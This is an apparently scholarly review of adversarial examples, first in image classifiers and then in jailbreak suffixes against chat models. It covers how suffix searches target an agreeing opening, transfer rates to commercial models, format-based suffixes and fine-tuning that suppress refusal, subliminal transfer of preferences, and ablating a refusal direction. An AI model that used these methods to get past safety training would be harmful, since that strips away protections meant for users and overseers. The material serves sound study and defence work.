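Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it gave the assigned label, right or wrong, for 99.9% of them. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture, although the network had been robust after a single pass through the training set. Nakkiran argues that it first learned the sensible rule and then had to memorize the mislabeled pictures. A mislabeled white square differs from its correctly labeled neighbours only in its noise, so to label it "black" the network's output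 has to change very steeply over a tiny distance. The output also changes steeply around new pictures, so an attacker can reverse the network's answer with a small change.

This result requires both kinds of noise. Engstrom and colleagues point out that without label noise or overfitting, ordinary networks trained on the squares don't become vulnerable. The vulnerability comes from how the training procedure responds to errors in the data, and the black and white squares themselves contain no pattern that the attack exploits.

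### A definition that admits too much

Under the formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues, even the squares have a non-robust feature, because any function of the picture counts as a feature. For every robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all the data but behaves erratically on other inputs. Nakkiran therefore calls the definition vacuous.

For example, suppose a function for the squares gives the same answer as average brightness whenever every pixel value is within 0.1 of −1 or +1, and the opposite answer otherwise. It always agrees with average brightness on the pictures in this problem, so it is equally useful. But each picture has 3,072 pixel values, and nearly always at least one of them lies within 0.001 of the edge of its range. Pushing that value over the edge reverses the function's answer. The function therefore qualifies as useful and non-robust, though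 its fragility has nothing to do with the pictures.

The objection is valid against the definition, but it does not refute the result from the deterministic set. Neither does Goh's point about mixtures of useful and useless features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their results support a finer distinction than their definitions can express.

In the comment that describes those mixtures, Goh also gives an idea of what a genuine non-robust feature may consist of. For a linear feature, which multiplies the pixel values by a list of weights $a$ and adds them up, the usefulness that remains under attack is

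$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is ordinary usefulness. The second is the most an attacker can subtract from it, which grows with the size limit $\epsilon$ and is large when the weights are large compared with how much the feature varies over the data. Goh split pictures of trucks and frogs into their main directions of variation and checked each direction separately. None was both useful and fragile, since the fragile ones predicted little. He then built useful, fragile features in two ways. First, he mixed a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. Second, he added up many weak, fragile directions, which he considers closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. An attacker may therefore be reversing many faint cues rather than one hidden texture.

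### How often an attack relies on a bug

Nakkiran showed that bugs exist but had to search for them deliberately. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks produce them. Their method uses four extra networks, trained exactly like the one under attack but from different random starting weights. For each successful attack, they measure how far the perturbation changes the average output of these four:

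$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output, $x_{src}$ the original picture and $x_{adv}$ the altered one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The divisor $\rho$ is the typical distance between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A value of 1 means the other networks' outputs for the original and altered pictures differ as much as their outputs for real pictures of the two classes typically do. A value near 0 means the alteration hardly changes their outputs, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs".

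The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The last column is for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
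| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks use bugs when the limit on changes to the image is very tight, but nearly all use features when it is looser. This is apparently because a bug takes less change to trigger, but the gradient leads mainly towards features when there is room to alter them. Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes equivalent to a little over 2/255 per pixel value, so their perturbations may have been a mixture of the two.

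Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature also stop working more easily when the picture is changed. Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped, flipped and recoloured the altered pictures, as they had done with the training pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of those built by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

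Sharpness-aware training reduced the bugs but didn't make the useful features harder to attack. Changing the useful features of a network trained this way took an average perturbation of 0.013 per pixel value, the same as for an ordinary network and about a quarter of what an adversarially trained one required. Because the training affected only one of the two weaknesses, the distinction between them is probably real. Crawford and colleagues nevertheless expect a continuous spectrum, with many attacks in between. Their measure also depends on similar networks learning the same useful features. If only one network in five had learned a real cue, an attack on that cue would count as a bug.

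### Features that share storage

Superposition may explain some of the cases in between. Each layer of a network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and researchers often describe a feature as a direction in that list, meaning a particular combination of numbers that grows when, say, wheels are present. A list of 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. A network that tracks more features than that has to let their directions overlap, and this is called superposition. The reading for feature $j$ then includes contributions from the others:

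$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's numbers, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The sum on the right is interference. An ordinary picture contains few features, so most $a_i$ are zero and the interference stays small. An attacker can increase it by raising many features slightly. If a hundred features each overlap with "car" by 0.2, raising each by 0.05 adds $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the reading for "car". That could be as much as a real car contributes, though no feature has changed much.

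*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input contained separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recompute the correct answer after an attack and count only genuine mistakes. Attacks succeeded when the network's middle layer had fewer numbers than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no genuine mistake when it had one number for each class.

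They also found that attacks computed by PGD closely matched the best attack predicted by theory, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. A close match is expected here because the network is linear, and for a linear network the theoretical formula is the gradient that PGD follows, whether or not features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the weakness. The comparison between wide and narrow layers is better evidence of that.

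In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues could only look for correlations. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as they had predicted from the overlaps between those classes. For CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the last layer before the output had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

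Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 numbers and found that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, a ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly there. They measured it indirectly by training a second model to break the network's activity down into separate features. This worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that they have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their indirect measures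 may miss part of what is happening and that other causes may contribute.

If they are right, many attacks are part bug and part feature. "Ship" and "horse" respond to patterns that help with real photographs, but their effect on "car" comes partly from how the network stores them. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabeling result in the same way. They suggest that perturbations combine parts of useful mechanisms, but they did not test this.

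Superposition also complicates the link between transfer and useful features. In the artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% transferred. So two networks can share a weakness because similar data led them to pack their features in similar ways. Crawford and colleagues' measure would presumably classify such an attack as feature-based.

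### Useful to whom

A pattern can also help a network trained on labels without being much use for anything else. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested this with three training methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The researchers used each method to train networks on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, then checked how well a simple classifier could read the correct label from what the networks had learned. They divided each score by the score for ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the methods, including training on labels, was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

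The non-robust features in this test came from classifiers trained on labels. Detecting a faint pattern that mainly predicts the label "cat" does little to help a network fill in missing patches. The result shows that a pattern's usefulness depends on the training task.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects this with an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Every emerald found before that time supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet we expect only the second to keep holding. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution shaped people to notice the properties that had been useful to generalize from. A network has no such history, so it may generalize successfully from properties that people never notice.

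Buckner therefore wants a theory for distinguishing artefacts, such as lens flares in photographs, from properties of the world that people happen to miss. Until there is one, we can't tell from good prediction alone whether a non-robust feature is a property of cats or an artefact.

At least some non-robust features seem to reflect the objects in the pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers. It also reports a stricter test than the one described earlier, using a classifier trained on a deterministic relabeled set. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, this classifier should have scored below chance on pictures containing only robust features. On a nine-class set of ImageNet pictures, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, against chance of about 11%. On CIFAR-10 it scored only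 11.1% to 14.3%, against chance of 10%, so the evidence there is thin.

These patterns can sometimes mislead people too. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. Viewers often took one picture of a cat for a dog, for example. In a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, people looked at nonsense images that computers label confidently and guessed which label the computer had given, doing well above chance on most of the images. This task measures whether people can predict a machine's mistake, not whether they make it themselves. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks capture what things look like to people but can't distinguish what things look like from what they are.

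### From a working attack to a goal

None of these explanations refers to anything the classifier is trying to achieve. Someone who glimpses an altered picture of a cat and reports a dog has made a mistake, which doesn't show that they wanted to see a dog. We know exactly what data the network trained on squares was given and what its training rewarded. The attack on it succeeds because of steepness left over from memorizing wrong labels.

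Another reason for caution is that the attacker can choose which wrong answer the network gives. On the squares, the same tiny change turns white into "black" and black into "white". Crawford and colleagues picked wrong labels at random for their CIFAR-10 pictures, and Nakkiran's method still produced the chosen label 98% of the time. If each success were evidence that the network favoured that label, the network would have to favour all ten. When an attack would have worked for almost any target, its success is little evidence that the network prefers one target to another, because the likelihood ratio is close to one.

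A bug reveals something about a single set of weights, and it often vanishes if someone crops the picture or retrains the network. A goal should affect behavior across varied situations, so a bug is nearly the opposite of one. An attack on a feature reveals a signal that the network relies on for many pictures and that other networks may share. Relying on a signal is different from having a goal, though this stability makes the two easier to confuse. A classifier that associates blue with airplanes, for example, does nothing to make pictures bluer. To argue that a system has a goal, researchers would need evidence that it still brings about the same outcome when the perturbation is absent and the usual route to that outcome is blocked.

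## Jailbreak suffixes: what the search asks for and whether the result carries usable signal

Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot has no label that an attacker can aim at, so the attacker first has to choose some text for the search to make more probable. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, aimed at the opening of the reply. Their search looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing to the request and restating it. In symbols, it lowers the loss

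$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(a \mid r, s)$$

Here $r$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $a$ the opening that the attacker has chosen. The loss is low when the model gives that opening a high probability. The search is coarser than the one for images, because an attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount but can only replace a token with a different one. The search uses the gradient to find swaps that might lower the loss, tries some of them and keeps the best.

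The search targets the opening of the reply because a harmful request has many possible answers. Searching for one particular answer would be needlessly narrow and would produce a suffix that fits only that request. Zou and colleagues also found that a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to supply the content. Targeting only the first word could fail, because a suffix containing an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" just as likely. The target opening therefore also restates the request, which keeps the reply on the subject.

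The loss measures how probable a few words chosen by the attacker are. It contains no term for harm or for anything the model might want. In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model output an exact harmful string, between 3 and 44 tokens long. They succeeded for 88 of 100 strings on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and for 57 of 100 on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The particular words the model outputs reflect the attacker's choice, as the wrong labels do in image attacks.

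The usual suffix attack optimizes only for the opening of the model's reply. The model writes the rest, which may include details the attacker didn't know. This continuation is weak evidence of a hidden inclination to cause harm, because it would look much the same without one. Pre-training rewards a model for continuing a text in keeping with how it began, and a base model that had never learned to refuse would do the same. The continuation does show that the model has the knowledge and continues text in the usual way.

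### The results of 2023

When Zou and colleagues computed a separate suffix for each harmful request, Vicuna-7B complied with 99 of 100 requests and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 56. When they computed a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones, it worked on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2. Surprisingly, the shared suffix did better on Llama-2 than suffixes tailored to each request. A search over 25 requests at once can't rely on the quirks of any one of them, which may push it towards signals that work more generally.

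The researchers then tried suffixes computed on open models against closed commercial ones. Their introduction reports success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. The detailed results differ slightly from these figures and depend heavily on how one counts successes. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each model answered.

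| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A suffix computed on Vicuna models | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| A suffix computed on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Several suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

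In the last row, a request counts as answered if any of the suffixes worked. This is a fair measure of the danger, since a real attacker can also try several times, but it overstates how well a suffix transfers. No single short suffix succeeded on even half the requests to any closed model. PaLM-2's replies varied between runs, so the researchers checked eight per request and counted a success if any of them complied, which put it at a further disadvantage. The 2.1% applies only to Claude 2, and its predecessor answered almost half the requests.

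### Later doubts about transfer

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the attack on 13 open models. The researchers used the model Llama-Guard to judge whether each reply was harmful, whereas the earlier work had looked for certain phrases. They also subtracted the success rate without a suffix, to avoid counting harmful replies the model would have given anyway. They tested each suffix on the same requests they had used to compute it, which should make success easier.

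But transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes computed on Vicuna worked to some extent on a few other models, but the average gain was zero on three that had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related method. Suffixes computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Even a direct attack was unreliable, as three suffixes computed on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that this search doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to the more resistant models, not that such suffixes can't exist.

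The same experiments show that two models can refuse nearly the same requests while depending on quite different signals. Some of the 13 models had learned to refuse only by imitating examples. Meade and colleagues made one of these by training a base version of Llama-2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average across five safety tests, compared with 0.0% for the model it had copied. Under attack, the models that had learned from examples were, as a group, much easier to break than the others, and the search needed fewer steps.

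All these closed models are now outdated. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working, and Meade and colleagues point out that a company may patch a model or filter its inputs without telling anyone. We therefore can't infer from either set of figures how a current commercial chatbot would respond to a newly computed suffix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't settle this either, because its finding on success rates covers attacks of every kind.

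The more recent *Snare* (2026) proposes a defence that adapts a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Suffixes computed on three families of open models still often succeeded on those models, but never worked on the adapted versions. Ordinary retraining, which isn't designed to block attacks, might affect the suffixes less. But a suffix that stops working after a small change to the weights has something in common with the bugs that Nakkiran built for image classifiers.

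### Shared data or shared motives

Attacks may transfer between language models for the same reason they transfer between image classifiers, which is that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Zou and colleagues suggest this explanation, since language models learn from overlapping text. They also note that Vicuna's developers trained it on replies from ChatGPT. This is a form of distillation, and attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between distilled models. Vicuna may have learned some of the cues that triggered ChatGPT's refusals, as well as the refusals themselves.

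GPT-3.5 was the easiest model to attack and Claude 2 the hardest, which fits this explanation but also fits others. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were newer and may have had better safety training, and Claude's chat interface seemed to filter the user's text. Zou and colleagues proposed distilling other models from GPT-4 and Claude to see whether attacks on those two would then succeed more often. Their paper contains a small step in that direction. Suffixes computed on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average over several closed models, than suffixes from other sources. The distillation explanation predicts that the gain would be largest on Claude, but an average can't show whether it was.

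Some suffixes may transfer simply because they contain readable instructions. Although the search starts from an arbitrary string, one suffix came to include a phrase that roughly asked for the opening the attackers wanted, and any model trained to follow instructions might respond to that. The table above limits how much this can explain, because a plain instruction to begin by agreeing worked on only 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, while the suffixes worked on at least 34.3%. Zou and colleagues also found that transfer improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, while the loss on the source models kept falling. The search seems to first find signals that many models share, then add details that matter only to the source models.

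Shared training data can explain everything in these results that a shared motive would. If suffixes transferred because models shared a hidden wish to comply, we would expect the clearest transfer between models from the same developer with nearly the same training. The two Llama-2 models were such a pair, but suffixes failed to transfer between them, while they did transfer between Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which came from different developers. This is weaker evidence against a shared motive than it seems, because the two Llama-2 models presumably shared most of their training text as well, so a simple version of the feature account also predicts transfer between them. The suffixes may also have been too weak on their own source model to transfer anywhere.

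### Suffixes that carry a style

The feature account also predicted that, for images, a new classifier could learn something useful from the perturbations. To test anything similar for suffixes, researchers have to find out what a suffix contains. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, modeled their work on that of Ilyas and colleagues and started with harmless data. They collected 1,000 ordinary requests and had a language model rewrite the answers, as poems for one set and as numbered points for the other. A filter removed anything harmful. For each set, they then searched for one suffix that would make a model answer any request in that format.

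They tested the suffixes on 500 other harmless requests to see whether the format appeared, and on 520 harmful ones to see whether the model complied. GPT-4 judged the results in the table.

| Model and suffix | Harmless requests answered in the format | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B, poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |
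| Mistral-7B, numbered points | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Mistral-7B had weaker safety training, so the results for Llama-2 are more informative. The search on Llama-2 used no harmful requests and had no target that involved agreeing to one. It optimized for numbered points, and the resulting suffix made the model comply with two thirds of the harmful requests it was tested on. To someone who didn't know the string's origin, it would have looked like any other jailbreak, but we know that compliance was a side effect of a formatting preference the researchers had supplied.

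The poem suffix controlled the format as well as the list suffix did, but it didn't cause a single harmful reply from Llama-2. So carrying a strong feature isn't enough for a suffix to jailbreak the model. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a numbered list fixes the first characters of the reply, where a refusal would normally begin, while a poem can open in many ways. That would make the list suffix an indirect version of the attack by Zou and colleagues.

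Zhao and colleagues also worked in the other direction, computing suffixes from pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, then adding them to harmless requests and reading the replies. Some suffixes gave the replies a recognizable style. One made the model write its advice as a BASIC program, and another made it repeat itself. These styles appeared in 54% to 63% of replies to harmless requests, and both suffixes got answers to about 90% of harmful ones. Both consisted of numbers fed directly into the network in place of tokens, which gives the search much more freedom than a user typing text has, though the researchers also found examples made of ordinary tokens. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that not every suffix produced a visible style, and they can't say whether the others had no feature or had one that nobody recognized. Because a feature could go unrecognized, the claim that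 jailbreak suffixes in general carry features is hard to refute, so the examples are best taken as evidence that some do.

A third experiment used no suffix. Zhao and colleagues trained several models, including a GPT model, on harmless examples that all shared one format or style, and the models largely stopped refusing. A developer who only wanted tidy lists could have caused this by accident. The result makes it more plausible that style and refusal compete to determine the reply, whether a suffix or training favors the style.

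Zhao and colleagues use "feature" in a slightly different sense from Ilyas and colleagues, to mean a property of the reply that a suffix produces rather than a property of the input. Showing that a suffix reliably produces lists therefore doesn't show that it contains a cue that helps the model tell harmful from harmless in ordinary requests.

### Training on text that people can't read

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, came closer to the relabeling experiments by training models on the strings themselves. They started with an ordinary sentence and searched for a string of jumbled text from which two language models could reconstruct it. For a sentence about a company's stock price rising by 20% in a week, the search produced code fragments and pieces of foreign words, with "stock", "price", "last" and "20%" still visible.

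Models that had played no part in the search could also use these strings. The researchers wrote short passages about things that don't exist, so that no model could answer questions about them from memory, and then replaced the passages with the jumbled versions the search had produced. Five other models averaged 98% on the original passages, 80% on the jumbled versions, and 54% when the original words were simply put in random order with some stray symbols. On simple arithmetic stories, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search had evidently made the strings easier to use than shuffling alone would, even for models with different designs and training.

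For the training experiment, the researchers shortened 1,000 instructions that had good answers. They trained base models on four versions of the set, all with the same readable answers. The instructions were natural in one version, jumbled in another, replaced by random tokens in a third, and missing in the fourth. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, on a broad collection of questions.

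| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Jumbled | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Missing | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

In a separate comparison, a judge model preferred the replies of models trained on jumbled instructions over those of models trained on natural ones 49.7% of the time, nearly a tie. The jumbled strings therefore carried enough information to teach a model to follow instructions. But a model can learn a good deal from the answers alone, as the third row shows, and for the two smaller models, adding the jumbled instructions improved the result by only two or three percentage points. The gap of almost twelve points for Llama-3-70B is more convincing evidence that the strings themselves helped.

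A second difficulty is that the strings are less opaque than they look. Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's internal state changed. The tokens that also occurred in the original sentence mattered most, and barring them from the search made the results much worse. Much of the effect may come from models picking out the familiar words and working out their order, which a patient person could also do to some extent. There is some evidence that models can also learn something about the jumbled form itself. Models trained on jumbled arithmetic problems later solved 31.8% of new jumbled ones, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the natural versions.

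### What a relabeling test for refusal would require

Duan and colleagues tested instruction following, and unlike in the relabeled pictures, the hidden and visible signals in their data didn't conflict. An exact counterpart to the picture experiment for refusal would start with a model that already refuses. Researchers would add suffixes that make it answer harmful requests and other suffixes that make it decline harmless ones. They would then train a fresh model on these altered requests, with answers to the harmful ones and refusals of the harmless ones, and test it on requests without suffixes.

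The new model would answer harmful requests and decline harmless ones if it learned from the visible requests. If the suffixes carried the cues that normally separate the two kinds of request, it might handle most requests correctly, even though its training examples all looked wrong. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment. Until someone reports such a result, the claim that jailbreak suffixes work through non-robust features in the strict sense is an analogy with some support.

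The test may not come out as neatly as it did for images, because the search has a different target. The most direct way to make a classifier output "cat" is to add whatever normally indicates a cat. The attack on a chatbot raises the probability that its reply begins with a particular opening. A suffix could do that by making the request look harmless, which would be the closest parallel to the image case. It could also do it by giving an instruction or imposing a format, which would leave the request looking as harmful as before. A new model trained on suffixes of those latter kinds would learn little about which requests are harmful, even though the suffixes contain usable signals.

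Another problem is that refusal has no natural label in the way a photograph of a cat does. Whether a photograph shows a cat doesn't depend on the network classifying it, and people could tell cats from dogs long before anyone trained a classifier. Whether a model should decline a borderline request depends on its developer's policy, which can differ between companies and change from year to year. Zou and colleagues expected to revise their list of harmful requests as developers changed what their models should prohibit. Predicting whether people will judge a request harmful is also different from predicting which reply safety training rewarded. "Useful" has to refer to the training signal here, so even a successful relabeling test would show only which cues go with refusal in one developer's examples.

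A suffix is visible and can be as strange as the attacker likes. Text attacks have no equivalent of the size limit on image perturbations, because a reader can nearly always see that a token has changed. Zou and colleagues consider this an advantage. They see no need for a limit, because no text that a user adds should make it right to give harmful instructions. That seems correct as a safety standard, but the lack of a limit makes it harder to find out what the model relies on, since a long visible string can change the meaning of the whole message. When a chatbot answers after a suffix, somebody has to check how it interpreted the request, which isn't necessary when a classifier mislabels a picture that we know still shows a panda.

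### Preferences passed on through numbers

The nonsense-looking strings discussed so far contained an instruction, a format or some scattered keywords. Such strings can also be connected with something closer to a motivation, as in the effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything else. They then train a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before, sometimes with a cat pun.

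Nobody can see the preference in the numbers, and the other language models that Cloud and colleagues used to inspect the data didn't find it either. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) say in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the numbers probably have no meaningful link with the animal, such as extra nines because cats have nine lives. They propose that the instruction disturbs the teacher's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights. The student has the same connections, so training on the numbers pushes it towards the teacher's preference.

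In their main test, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights before making the teacher and the student from them. If the link depended on meaning, noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that a signal can be arbitrary, as the bugs in image classifiers are, and still carry a preference from one model to another, though Hadley and Gultepe don't regard it as proof that accidental connections explain the whole effect.

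Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it arises only when the student is trained with LoRA, and only at suitable settings. It also depended on context. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies when it had the same background instructions as in training, and in 13% when it had none. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary. They got the effect in a small model through ordinary training of all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. The table shows some of their results for small models trained on numbers, and compares each student with controls that learned from a teacher without the preference.

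| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the median increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the animal. Part of the signal was simply how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies and used them to draw random numbers for new lists. The new lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers nearly removed the effect, so what carries the preference apparently differs from model to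 model.

A favourite animal is a minimal kind of motivation, and a preference that fades when the background instructions change falls well short of a goal in the sense used here. The student answers questions differently, but nobody has observed it working around an obstacle to act on a preference for cats. The result still rules out one quick argument against the hidden-inclination reading, namely that a string meaningless to people can't have anything to do with what a model prefers.

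This doesn't show that a jailbreak suffix has such a connection. Training on the numbers passes on a preference by changing the student's weights over thousands of examples, while a suffix leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers also knew about the preference for cats because they had given it to the teacher. To identify the effect, they had to compare the student with controls trained on a neutral teacher's numbers and ask it questions unrelated to numbers. The equivalent test for a suffix would be to look for the supposed inclination in the model's responses to requests that don't contain the suffix.

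If subliminal learning can pass on preferences as well as cues, Vicuna might have picked up both from training on ChatGPT's outputs. Training on numbers passes on little between unrelated models, but Vicuna was trained on readable conversations, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Vicuna and ChatGPT could therefore share a disposition, but a suffix transferring from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 can't show that they do, because shared cues would produce the same transfer.

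## What a suffix changes inside a language model

A harmful answer looks the same whether the model failed to detect that the request was harmful or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the numbers the network computes between receiving the request and producing the first word of its reply, and use them to test three hypotheses about what a successful suffix does.

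On the misreading hypothesis, the suffix makes the model represent the request as harmless, so the model answers it. This would be the closest match to the panda example. On the failed-refusal hypothesis, the model still represents the request as harmful, but this no longer triggers a refusal. On the changed-aim hypothesis, the suffix makes the model pursue a different aim, perhaps one that safety training had hidden but not removed. Similarly, the bank clerk who paid out on a forged signature might have believed it was real, spotted the forgery but pressed a disconnected alarm button, or decided to help the forger.

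| Hypothesis | Signal that the request is harmful | Signal to refuse | Behavior on other requests with the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Falls | Falls | Much as before |
| Failed refusal | Stays high | Falls | Much as before |
| Changed aim | Could do either | Falls | Shifts towards the new aim |

A network "registers" harm if its internal numbers differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests. This doesn't imply awareness. Every hypothesis in the table predicts a weaker signal to refuse, so measuring that signal alone can't show which one is correct.

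### The refusal direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in its input. Each layer updates these numbers, partly through a step called attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones but never backwards. Chat software places a few fixed marker tokens after the user's text to show that the reply comes next. Attention can carry information from the whole request to the last marker, and the first word of the reply depends directly on the activations there.

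Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations at these markers for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. For a given layer and marker, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H} x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} x(t)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $S$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ is the list of activations for request $t$. Each combination of layer and marker gives a slightly different candidate for $r$. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

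The researchers tested the result in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. These models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then removed the direction by zeroing the part of every activation that points along it, and the models refused far less often and gave harmful answers. When they instead added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those requests.

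The models changed little in other ways. In the largest model of each of the five families, removing the direction changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because some of its questions, such as those on misinformation and stereotypes, are close to topics the models refuse. Preliminary checks found no change in the models' personality in conversation. This matters for the changed-aim hypothesis because it shows that a model can start answering harmful requests without any other sign that its aims have changed.

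It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. When they added the direction to a Gemma model and asked about the health benefits of yoga, the model declined to list any, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Perhaps the direction made the model represent yoga as harmful. Or perhaps it only made the model begin a refusal, and the model then continued with the sort of reason that usually follows one.

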